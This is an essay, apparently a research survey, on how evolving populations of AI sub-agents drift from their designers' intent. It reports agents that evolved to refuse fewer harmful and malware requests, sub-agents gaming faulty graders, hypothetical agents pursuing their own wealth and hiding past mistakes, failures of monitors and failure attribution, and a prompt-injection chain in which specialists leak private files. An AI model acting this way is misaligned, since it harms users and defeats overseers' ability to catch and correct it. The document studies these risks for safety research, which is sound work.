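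The workflow test comes closest to selection, because over twenty iterations the system tried many workflows and kept the one that solved the most programming problems. The winner generated three answers and combined them. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. When the request was for malicious software, the combining step tended to choose the most complete answer, which was also the most dangerous. The score did not include safety, so variants that became less safe were not penalized.

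The tool tests are better evidence of a weakness in the agents than of a change in them. Agents built and reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of trials on average, but Shao and colleagues designed each trial around a known vulnerability, and there is no figure for an earlier version of the agent to compare this with. Agents did not compete with one another for survival in any of the four kinds of test.

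*SEABench* (2026) is a larger and more direct comparison. Evolved agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 of 3,435 (24%) for agents that had not evolved. This is evidence that self-improvement can make agents less safe. It doesn't measure how often this happens in normal use, because the benchmark targets situations in which user satisfaction and pressure from the environment lead to unsafe behaviour.

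### Whether a better score would fix it

All this resembles reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. The cause is a flawed score, and a better one can fix the behaviour. Sims solved his problem by changing when he measured speed, and Lo and Zhao's search converges on the correct behaviour when the evaluator has the correct target. But in an evolving population, correcting the score leaves some of the damage in place.

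One reason is that correcting the score doesn't remove what sub-agents have already inherited. Suppose 90% of the specialists lack the check on the fiscal period when engineers repair the filings grader. If specialists without the check now leave half as many descendants as the others, their share falls to 10% within seven generations. If they leave 95 descendants for every 100 the others leave, it takes 86 generations. If the repair only removes their advantage, so that both kinds leave equally many descendants, selection doesn't remove them at all.

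Unsafe behavior can also persist without selection. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) finds that a single self-improving agent can save an unsafe success as a skill and reuse it. Shao and colleagues gave one retrained model additional safety training, which raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%.

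Selection also spreads successful tricks, because an agent that finds one can pass it to all its descendants. Some methods of choosing parents would add to this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that guides its search by measuring whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). This could help it find ancestors that lead to later improvements. But if the descendants inherit a way to cheat the test, their inflated scores would count in favour of the entire branch.

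The pressure against costly safety checks is harder to fix, because it can arise even when the score is correct. Suppose a check costs 1 per task and prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in every 100 tasks and cause damage of 1,000. The check saves the owner 10 per task on average. Suppose also that the grader detects every accident and charges the full damage to the sub-agent responsible, but the sub-agent owns only 20. It pays 20 and goes bankrupt, and the owner bears the other 980. Skipping the check therefore saves the sub-agent 1 per task and costs it only 0.2 on average.

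Most careless sub-agents would also look safe for a while. If a generation lasts 20 tasks, about 82% of them would finish it without an accident, with more money than their careful rivals and more chances to reproduce. To prevent this, the designer would have to change who bears the loss or stop sub-agents from dropping the check. A more accurate grader would not help.

This pressure follows from how sub-agents go bankrupt, but experiments have not yet isolated it. The weak trend away from separate verifiers in Qi and colleagues' research runs may have been unrelated to cost. A direct test would give two populations the same accurate grader, charge only one of them for safety checks, and count how many sub-agents in each still run the checks after many generations.

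## How a sub-agent could acquire a goal of its own

Sub-agent E has no goal. It habitually answers without checking the fiscal period, and it profits because a faulty grader happens to reward that habit. If engineers repair the grader, E keeps skipping the check and loses money. A sub-agent that pursued wealth as a goal would be harder to correct, because it would look for another way to make a profit.

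### Habits and goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Selection can likewise shape a sub-agent that earns a lot of money even though nothing inside it represents money. A learned optimiser, meaning an optimiser produced by training, may have an objective that differs from the score used to train it.

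A lineage can look more purposeful than any of its members. In Ofria's experiments with Avida, lineages got past two versions of his test through many generations of mutation and selection, without any single program working out how to do it.

To test a sub-agent for a goal, engineers would therefore first stop all births, removals and rewriting, so that only the sub-agent itself can adapt. They could then look for evidence of these kinds:

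- When they block its usual route to a result, it reaches the same result by a different one.
- When its usual behaviour stops producing the result, it gives up the behaviour.
- Its prompt or its network contains something that represents the result, and editing that part changes what it pursues.

The behavioural tests are indirect, since a sub-agent with enough habits could pass both in familiar situations. Passing them in a situation unlike any its lineage has met is stronger evidence that it has a goal.

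### The argument

Hubinger and colleagues wrote about trained systems in general, but their argument also applies to populations. It has four premises:

1. Selection acts on what sub-agents do and not on why they do it.
2. Several goals can produce the same behaviour in training.
3. Some successful sub-agents are learned optimisers.
4. In new conditions, goals that used to produce the same behaviour lead to different behaviour.

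If all four are true, a population can contain capable sub-agents that pursue a goal nobody chose, and no test under the old conditions will expose them.

Suppose two specialists, F and G, supply final answers to the filings questions. F aims to answer correctly, and G aims to keep its wealth above zero. In training, an accurate grader pays 10 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and checking the fiscal period costs 1. G can stay solvent only by being right, so it makes the same checks as F, and their behaviour differs only later. During training, both bid 8, net 1 per correct answer and leave the same number of descendants.

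| Situation | F (correct answers) | G (own wealth) |
|---|---|---|
| The grader is accurate | Checks the period | Checks the period |
| Customers pay for any confident answer | Checks the period | Skips the check |
| The filings don't settle the question, and only a definite answer earns money | Reports that there is no answer | Guesses |
| Reporting an old mistake would lead to a fine | Reports it | Doesn't report it |

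*Open question* (Christiano, 2018) describes a similar case, in which someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and finds one that predicts well only because good predictors survive. Under different conditions, that algorithm may make "predictions" that serve its own ends. Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether this was a real problem.

### Selection acts on behaviour

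Hubinger and colleagues express the first premise as two formulas. Training picks the parameters θ that maximise O_base(π_θ), the training score of the policy π_θ that those parameters produce. A learned optimiser picks the policy that maximises its own objective, O_mesa. Training evaluates only the policy, so O_mesa affects the outcome only through behaviour.

Selecting agents by their training score can waste information. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the training score depends on the lamp. Because of the delay, an observer could work out from the data that the light earns the reward and the button press does not. But an agent that aims to press the button and an agent that aims for light both press it as often as they can, so they get the same score and selection can't separate them.

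Besides selecting on behaviour, designers can read prompts and remove any sub-agent instructed to protect its balance. This would catch stated aims, but an instruction such as "avoid questions you may get wrong" could serve either F or G, and most of a sub-agent's behaviour comes from the frozen model. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered selecting neural networks on their internal workings desirable but not yet feasible, mainly because researchers could not see clearly enough what a network was computing.

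### Several goals fit the same behaviour

In another of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. It could be aiming for doors or for red things. Mazes with blue doors and red furniture would distinguish the two goals, and the designer could add them to training. Similarly, a designer could include unanswerable questions about filings and reward sub-agents for reporting that they have no answer. G would then learn to report this too, but the two specialists would still differ in how they treat old mistakes. More varied training rules out more wrong goals, but only those that differ from the right one in situations the designer thought to include.

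Hubinger and colleagues also argue that wrong goals often take less computation to pursue. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Because stubbing a toe hurts, a child can learn to avoid it without this calculation. A sub-agent's balance could be a similar shortcut, provided that the sub-agent can see it, because reading a single number is easier than judging whether an answer is correct.

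G resembles a cleaning robot described in the same paper. The robot's goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans floors well until it discovers the soil in a potted plant. During training, cleaning floors is the easiest way for it to collect dust, so its behavior doesn't reveal that it has the wrong goal.

They add that far more objectives fit the training data by accident than match the designers' intent, and that some of these will be simpler. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of possible goals doesn't determine which ones a training process is likely to produce. A language model already has a concept of a correct answer, and the founding prompts in the filings economy are requests for useful work. Producing a sub-agent like F may therefore require less change to its founder than producing one like G.

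### Whether successful sub-agents would search

Fixed rules are enough for some tasks. Nobody needs to search in order to play perfect noughts and crosses, for example. Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to show when search becomes worthwhile. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a component that does x bits of search whenever it meets a situation. Each situation then receives

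(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and a component that can do 10 bits of search costs 500 to build.

| Kinds of situation | Fixed rules only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits | 60 bits |
| 50 | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 100 | 10 bits | 15 bits |

With these invented numbers, search works better than rules once there are more than 50 kinds of situation, because rules have to cover every case in advance, while search deals only with the case at hand. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy because real situations have a lot in common.

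The model suggests that narrow specialists are less likely to become learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues propose dividing work among many restricted services as a possible safeguard. But a specialist that sets its own bids also has to deal with rivals and customers that keep changing, so its situation may be more varied than its assigned task suggests.

Prompts and computing charges have opposite effects on whether a sub-agent comes to use search. A general method for getting through mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one long maze, so pressure for short descriptions favours search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution works under this pressure because a genome specifies a brain only indirectly, while ordinary training sets every weight directly. An evolving prompt is more like a genome, because a page of text has to guide behaviour in every situation.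 Charging for computation, as the Hayek machine did, discourages search while the sub-agent is working. But if search appears anyway, the same charge favours a goal that takes little computation, such as a high balance, over one that requires working out what the designers intended.

Sub-agents that run on language models can already plan towards an objective stated in words, so one new sentence in a prompt could give a sub-agent a different objective. This weakens the common objection that selection will prefer habits to search because habits take less computation, which was more persuasive when a population had to develop search from random code. It is less clear whether such planning meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimiser, because a sensible plan doesn't prove that the network searches using an objective represented inside it. In their 2019 paper, which is theoretical,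 they wrote that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimisers and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

### Whether selection would correct a wrong goal

When a sub-agent's goal stops matching the intended one in new conditions, the population may still recover because selection continues. In the maze example, once the doors are blue, an agent that runs to red furniture earns no reward, and the system removes it.

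It doesn't work for G. When customers pay for any confident answer, G skips the check and saves its cost, so it can outbid F, as E outbid C, and leave more descendants. Selection favours G exactly when G's goal starts to do harm. If payments stay accurate, F and G keep behaving alike, and selection still does not favour F. A goal that tracks survival is therefore harder to remove than an arbitrary one such as reaching red things.

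### Traits that protect wealth

When sub-agents need wealth to survive, selection can favour protective behaviour even in those without goals. Suppose each sub-agent starts with a wealth of 20 and pays 8 for each question it takes. A safe question always pays 9, while a risky one pays 40 with a probability of 30% and otherwise nothing, an average of 12. The owner would prefer sub-agents that take the risky questions, which pay 3 more on average.

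But 49% of the specialists that take risky questions lose their first two, which leaves them with 4, and they can't afford a third question. No cautious specialist runs short of money. If the system replaces those that do with copies of randomly chosen survivors, caution spreads, which leaves the owner worse off.

Breeding only from the richest sub-agents favors risk-taking instead. After two questions, a cautious specialist has 22, a sub-agent that won one risky question has 44, and one that won two has 84. The parents would all be risk-takers, including some that had just been lucky. Selecting by wealth can therefore favor too much caution or too little, depending on how the system removes and copies sub-agents.

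A sub-agent that protects its wealth does no harm if it can get rich only by making the whole system more productive, as Baum intended, and if the system is rewarded for what its designers want. Protecting wealth becomes harmful when a sub-agent can stay rich in other ways, such as by withholding a stored page from a competitor or refusing a necessary step that earns little.

### Selection at two levels

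Whether helpful behaviour survives also depends on whether the system copies individuals or groups. Suppose there are two groups of 100 members. Cooperators spend some of their income storing pages that anyone in their group can use, while selfish members use the pages but store none. If p is the share of cooperators in a group, each selfish member of that group leaves 1 + 2p descendants, and each cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer.

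| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Descendants of each cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
| Descendants of each selfish member | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Cooperators after | 192 of 244 (78.7%) | 24 of 136 (17.6%) | 216 of 380 (56.8%) |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole, because the group with more cooperators grows faster and contributes more to the total. The Price equation separates the two effects, with z as the share of cooperators in a group and w as the group's relative growth. Selection between groups raises the overall share by 8.5 percentage points, and the losses within groups lower it by 1.7.

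The gain doesn't last if the groups just keep growing. Cooperators reach about 70% of the total by the fifth generation, but by then almost everyone belongs to the first group, where the share of cooperators is still shrinking, so their overall share starts to fall. To preserve cooperation, the system would have to keep forming new groups that differ in their share of cooperators and favouring the more productive ones.

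A designer who ranks the members of each team by their own earnings will select selfish members. Copying whole teams according to their results can select helpful members instead, but it is slower, because each team provides only one result, and it also copies the selfish members of good teams. It doesn't fix a faulty score either. If the grader rewards confident mistakes, the winning team may be the one whose members cooperate best at producing them.

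### Patterns that exploit the search

A trait can also spread by exploiting the way a system searches for improvements. Wentworth (2020) calls these self-reinforcing patterns "demons" in *Demons in Imperfect Search*. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce well, but some genes bias which variants offspring inherit. A gene that does this and produces mostly male offspring can spread until the species dies out. Similarly, managers can change how their company measures performance to make their own decisions look good, which makes it easier for them to change the measures again.

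A reader of the essay added the example of EURISKO, a learning program that Miller and Drexler compared with markets. One of its rules inserted its own name as the creator of other useful rules. In an economy like the Hayek machine, which paid creators part of their descendants' profits, such a rule would collect income from rules it had not created.

A prompt could contain a similar trick. Suppose a model rewrites prompts when copying them and drops an ordinary instruction one time in five, but one instruction includes a request to keep it unchanged. That instruction would outlast the others even if it added nothing to the earnings of the sub-agents carrying it. In the Price equation, its advantage would appear in the transmission term.

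None of these examples requires a goal. Other readers asked how demons differ from local minima, the ordinary dead ends where a search gets stuck. Wentworth answered that the patterns compete, and those that steer the search best displace the others, creating a second selection process inside the first. He didn't know what conditions would produce this. *Tessellating Hills* (2020) reports finding the effect in gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, on a fairly simple mathematical function. But the function had a self-strengthening effect built in, so the result shows that such patterns are possible but not that they are common.

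### Competition inside one network

If gradient descent can favour self-reinforcing patterns, sub-agents might form inside a single network even if nobody builds a population of them. Experiments on small networks show circuits competing during training.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on lists of 40 values, each either 1 or −1. The correct answer was the product of the values in three fixed positions, which the network had to learn. It soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%, and by then a group of six or eight neurons controlled its output. Their weights had begun to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, while a penalty on large weights shrank most of the others towards zero. Merrill and colleagues describe this as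 a sparse subnetwork taking over from a dense one.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied how neural networks learn addition in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. Networks can solve it by arranging the numbers in circles, and many circles are possible, depending on which numbers are neighbours. The random starting weights contain traces of them all, but only three to five survive training. Circles that started stronger or grew faster were more likely to survive. When the experimenters made one circle much stronger than the rest at the start, it survived almost every time.

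Ding and colleagues call initial strength and growth "fitness", but circles don't leave altered copies of themselves, so they have no descendants to count. The surviving circles also depend on one another. A single circle could not do the addition, and it took three to bring the error close to zero.

Competitors within a network can share parts. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that was given two labelled images and had to label a third. It could copy the label of the matching image, or use an association learned in training to pick which of the two labels belonged to the new one. Copying dominated early in training, and the second strategy later replaced it. Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, while the first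 layer changed its function. Copying emerged quickly only because the slower strategy was developing the shared layer at the same time. Because of this overlap, it would be hard to separate the two competitors within the network.

The winner can also depend on the amount and variety of training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. The network could memorise the processes or learn a general method that also worked on new ones. With few processes it memorised them, and with very many it used the general method. In between, it learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorisation, so a test partway through training would have found a general ability that later disappeared. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary of this middle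 range to which circuit forms first, and the upper boundary to how many processes the network can store.

Designers can also add competition on purpose. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) uses a training score that makes parts of a network compete for inputs, and produces specialised modules without losing accuracy. Most of its experiments divide a single layer and none divides more than three layers, which the paper says is too few to claim that a whole network computes in modules.

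In these experiments, a circuit is a way of computing an answer, and it wins when training strengthens it more than its rivals. It is not yet an agent with a goal. None of the results shows a circuit that represents an outcome, chooses between ways of reaching it, or acts to protect its own weights. Hubinger and colleagues use the idea of a learned optimiser to mean a network that itself carries out a search, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent that emerges inside a network. In an evolving population, one sub-agent could be such a network.

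### The analogy with biological evolution

People often illustrate the argument with human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but the people it produced care about food, company and comfort, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues also use this example, but they don't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny and base their argument on other grounds.

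*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become much more capable and existing safety methods stop working. Pope argues that human progress accelerated enormously once culture let people pass on even a little of what they had learned. Without culture, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and selection changes the species' genes only slightly each generation. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning steps in the 20 years of one generation. Ordinary AI training doesn't discard billions of steps of learning in this way.

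Pope also argues that the gap between human desires and genetic fitness is poor evidence about what a trained system will do when its inputs change. The argument from evolution depends on treating humans as a system trained in one environment and then used in another. But each person's brain learns afresh, so people today are more like a new training run on different data.

Critics dispute both Pope's history and his conclusion. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of his account of evolution misleading and objects to his claim that animals lose everything they learn when they die. Some animals do pass on learned behaviour, such as birdsong. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that explaining one episode in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether. He says the same standard would rule out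 most arguments from historical comparison. These replies count against Pope's strongest claim, that evolution should not serve even as an illustration, but they don't supply the missing mechanism in ordinary training.

Some evolving populations, however, do have two levels. If the sub-agents are neural networks that learn between rounds of selection, learning changes what each network does and selection determines which networks are copied. This is closer to biological evolution than the training Pope had in mind, so his objection is weaker here, but it still partly applies. Descendants can start from their parents' learned weights, so what the parents learned isn't lost. Designers also choose what the networks learn from, and can select often enough that learning never runs for billions of steps without supervision.

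The analogy fits less well when sub-agents are prompts on a frozen model. Their weights don't change during their lifetimes, and most of their tendencies come from training done before the population existed. An unintended goal could therefore come from the model itself, and selection would only spread the prompts that bring it out.

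## Why a changing population is hard to inspect

Overseers would want to find such prompts before selection spreads them. They would have to read the sub-agents, trace failures to the ones responsible and work out how the sub-agents behave together, all before the population changed again.

### Reading the sub-agents

How well people can read evolved programs depends partly on the programming language. Baum and Durdanovic tried several languages in successive versions of the Hayek machine. The second version used a low-level language inspired by Tierra, in which a program resembles a list of machine instructions. The programs it evolved worked badly, and people could not understand them.

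The third version, which solved the 200-block problems, used nested expressions. Each part had a type, such as number or colour, so no program could compare a colour with a number. The evolved bidding rules were still complicated, but with the help of Maple, an algebra program, the experimenters reduced them to the short formula built on NumCorrect, the count of correct blocks. Supplying NumCorrect as a single named function probably made this easier. When the machine had to build that function itself, it produced a complex loop.

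Some creation agents written in the same language were still hard to understand. A creation agent modifies other programs, so its effect depends on which programs exist when it runs. Someone who understood every symbol in its code would still need to know the rest of the population to predict what it would produce. Size is also a problem, since a single program for the Rush Hour puzzles could contain up to 20,000 elements.

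Prompts are far easier to read. Overseers can search a whole population for an instruction, compare a child with its parent line by line, and count how many members have a trait. But at a minute per prompt, reading a population of 1,000 takes about 17 hours, and overseers have to start again with each generation.

A prompt alone doesn't determine what a sub-agent will do, because the frozen model supplies most of the behaviour, and nobody can read its weights the way they can read a prompt. Sub-agent E's prompt looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that its ancestors' prompts included an instruction to check the fiscal period. If the developer swaps in a newer model, every prompt in the population may have different effects, even though the text hasn't changed.

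Reading what sub-agents write as they work doesn't fill this gap. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied silent failures, in which an agent stops before the task is done, reports no error and answers fluently. The agent served simulated airline and retail customers. Given one failed run and one successful run, a monitor that tracked the model's internal activity rated the failed run as more unusual 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor that compared the text of the runs did so 55% of the time, and a language model that judged the transcripts did no better than guessing.

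The text monitor's accuracy also depended on which model wrote the other side of the conversation. In a related comparison, it was 81% accurate when GPT-4o played the customer and 55% when a different model did, while the internal monitor was about 80% accurate with both. In a population, the other side is written by sub-agents, which selection keeps replacing.

The internal monitor was right only 62% of the time on failures that produced no tool error. It also learns what is normal from past successful runs, which would probably become a poor guide as the prompts evolved.

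### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose an overseer knows the answer about Lam is wrong and has a log of every action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete record does not establish why a run failed. The payments don't establish the cause either, since B profited from D's mistake.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) turned the problem into a test. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several such mistakes, they count the earliest. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems this way, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

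They then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step, using three methods. The figures below are averages over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer given to GPT-4o.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Examine one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |

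Reading the whole log at once was the best method for naming the agent, but it was worse than guessing at finding the step. The best method for finding the step barely beat chance. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

Later methods do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns the log into a graph before looking for the error. Each node summarises what an agent received and produced, and each link marks a place where later work reused something faulty from earlier work. The model follows the links backwards from the failure and checks each one against the log. On systems assembled by an algorithm, the method identified the right step in 55.2% of failures and the right agent in 71.2%, using Claude Opus 5.

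Much of this progress comes from better models. Given only the raw log, Opus 5 found the right step 46.4% of the time. The logs were also short, with at most ten steps. On Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five specialists with much longer logs, the new method found the right step in 29.3% of failures, the same as two earlier methods.

A judge can name the right agent without identifying what went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of failures on the hand-built system but the right step in only 6.9%. Naming the agent might be enough for a system that only removes sub-agents, although at 71.2% accuracy more than a quarter of the removals would be wrong. Writing an amended version of a sub-agent, as the economy of Qi and colleagues does, also requires identifying what went wrong.

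Patterns across many failures are easier to find than the cause of any one. Zhang and colleagues found that their three methods often failed to identify the cause of an individual failure, but all three correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures. Overseers have less chance to use this approach when the population keeps changing. A sub-agent that fails in 5% of tasks and performs 20 tasks before the next round of selection produces one failure to study on average. Pooling failures by lineage would give overseers more to study, but the pooled failures would be useful only if the related sub-agents still behave alike.

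Some of the reported accuracy may reflect how people label failures. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step was right in 67% to 96% of the failures in their data. Most of those agents had given up, and the label marked where they stopped. When the researchers replayed the runs, only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained a step that put success out of reach, and the rule did little better than chance on those. The study used single agents, and several published methods clearly outperform such rules on other data, but the result shows that many failures have no decisive step.

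Other failures have several causes. Suppose the filings specialist prefers annual reports because they are complete, and the page reader stores only the first 30 pages of a document to save money. Both habits are sensible, but the figure the system needs is on page 60. Changing either habit would prevent the failure. Under the rule that the earliest mistake counts, the fault lies with the filings specialist, though an engineer might reasonably prefer to fix the page reader. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore argues that methods should look for a set of plausible causes. Better records would not help with the harder case that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "diffuse causation", in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and only the whole group can be held responsible.

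Experiments can test a suspected cause more directly than reading can. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step under the same policy and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its published validation uses artificial cases with known causes. Like difference rewards, this approach needs many extra runs. In an evolving population, it also needs a saved copy of every sub-agent that took part, including those that selection has since removed.

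Even a correct diagnosis of one run leaves out part of the cause. When E gives a wrong answer, a good method would identify E's last step as the error. But the population is full of sub-agents like E because an earlier rewrite dropped an instruction and a grader rewarded the result. The benchmarks above test only the search for a cause within a single run.

### Judging the whole from its parts

Tracing failures backwards may be difficult, but testing each sub-agent in advance is also a weak way to predict how the group will behave. In a simple guessing game that illustrates the problem, ten players each propose a whole number, and the sum must match a hidden target. They cannot talk to each other and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

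A single player can easily find a target of 303 by narrowing the range after each guess. But if ten identical players try to reach 303 with the sum of their guesses, and all make the same guess each time, the sum is always a multiple of ten, and they can go back and forth between 300 and 310 forever. Testing one player alone would not reveal this problem, even if that player scored perfectly. The group succeeds only if some players guess differently from others.

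Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this game to look for properties of a group that its separate members don't reveal. The measurements are based on synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. Suppose two sub-agents each write 0 or 1 at random, and the system fails whenever the two digits differ. An overseer who watched either sub-agent alone would find nothing wrong and couldn't predict the failures, but one who saw both digits could predict every failure.

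One of Riedl's tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and t is the round. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive when the group's present error predicts its next error better than the sum of the members' separate contributions does. The test can miss synergy because S subtracts information that several agents share once for each of them.

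Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Pooled across groups, the evidence of synergy was strong in every condition. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. An overseer could therefore learn something about a type of group from hundreds of runs, but very little about any one group.

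The prompts strongly affected how the groups coordinated. The guesses of three agents taken together helped to predict the group's next error only in the condition with the instruction to consider others. Yet the share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly among the three conditions, so someone who monitored only success would have missed the change. In an evolving population, a language model could add a similar instruction while rewriting a prompt.

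Synergy isn't a sign of danger. Riedl found that groups did better when they combined synergy with overlapping information, and that neither predicted success alone. The experiments used only one game, in which agents didn't communicate, and two of the three main measures cover only pairs or triplets of agents. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) nevertheless treats tests of this kind as the right way to check whether a team is more than the sum of its parts. Developers often claim that it is simply because the team beat a single agent.

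Individually safe agents might still form an unsafe population. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that dangers in evolving populations can emerge from the relationships between agents, so securing each agent in isolation is not enough. Their main experiments do not test this directly, because they measure whether attacks persist in two agent frameworks and do not compare the safety of a population with that of its members. The digit example shows that safe individuals can form an unsafe population in principle, but not how often this happens in real systems.

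### When a test result expires

Even an accurate test of the whole population describes it only at one moment. In the Price equation example, 10% of sub-agents carry a trait, and each carrier leaves 1.5 times as many descendants as a non-carrier. Suppose carriers break a safety rule in 5% of their tasks and non-carriers in 0.1%. If all sub-agents do the same number of tasks, the population breaks the rule in 0.59% of tasks and passes a test with a limit of 1%.

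| Generation | Share carrying the trait | Tasks that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.59% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 0.80% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.08% |
| 5 | 46% | 2.34% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 4.34% |

The population exceeds the limit in the second generation because the proportions of each kind of sub-agent have changed. No sub-agent has changed, and each kind still breaks the rule exactly as often as it did in the test.

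A rarer trait would keep the result valid for longer. If carriers began as 1% of the population, the rate in the first test would be only 0.15%, but the population would still pass the limit in the eighth generation. The same happens if carriers start at 10% but leave only 1.1 descendants for every one that the others leave. An overseer therefore can't infer from a low rate today how long the result will last, because that depends on whether the sub-agents that break the rule are also the ones that reproduce.

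The rate can also rise before any sub-agent reproduces. The table assumes that work is spread evenly, but in an auction economy the highest bidder does the work. If carriers make up 10% of the population and win 40% of the auctions, the rate is already 2.06%. A test that gave each sub-agent the same number of tasks would miss this.

Testing sub-agents individually takes many tasks. A carrier has a 36% chance of completing 20 tasks without breaking the rule. To be 95% confident that a sub-agent's violation rate is below 1%, an overseer would need to see about 300 tasks in a row without a violation. For 1,000 sub-agents, that means 300,000 tasks per generation. Overseers can test a frozen copy of the population, but the result applies to that copy, and the working population keeps changing in the meantime.

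The old results do not cover new variants either. Baum and Durdanovic had a mild form of this problem, since their score described the Hayek machine only while the creation of sub-agents was suspended. Old variants can also behave differently when the sub-agents around them change. A page reader that never passed on a false figure may start to do so when a new filings specialist sends it unreliable sources, even though its own prompt has not changed.

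The figures in the table are invented, but real safety results can go out of date quickly. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests after only three rounds of ordinary programming work. That change came from a single agent adding to its own memory. A population would also drift through selection, even if no member learned anything.

### The case for divided systems

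By contrast, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that many deliberately limited agents would be safer than one large general model. A single model mixes all its abilities in one network, while a narrow agent does fewer things and is easier to predict. Engineers can specify what each agent may receive, return and use, and test it against that specification. They can also log the messages between agents for people or other models to read. If one agent fails, they can change it without retraining the rest.

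They offer this as a position, not an experimental result, and they raise the main objection themselves, which is that a system of simple agents can be harder to predict than one model. They reply that the relevant evidence changes. Overseers may understand less about how the whole system produces its behaviour, but they can watch and control more of what passes between the parts, provided that communication stays in readable channels.

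That condition is hard to meet. An assistant that reads private files, reads untrusted web pages and sends messages to outsiders is vulnerable, because a web page can contain instructions to leak the files. Hyland and colleagues therefore advise against giving all three powers to one agent. But if three specialists have one power each and pass free text to one another, the page reader can pass on the malicious instruction, the file reader can follow it, and the third specialist can send the files. The group then has a weakness that no member has alone. Splitting the work helps only if software also limits what the specialists can pass to each other.

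The case for divided systems is strongest when engineers choose the members and keep them the same between tests. If the final-answer specialist makes a mistake, engineers can give it the same inputs again, correct it and keep the rest of the team. Some advantages remain when the members evolve. In the filings economy, each specialist has access to only one tool, so the page reader cannot search for filings however its prompt is rewritten. Unlike a single network doing the same work internally, even a population that changes quickly leaves a record of which sub-agent passed what to whom.

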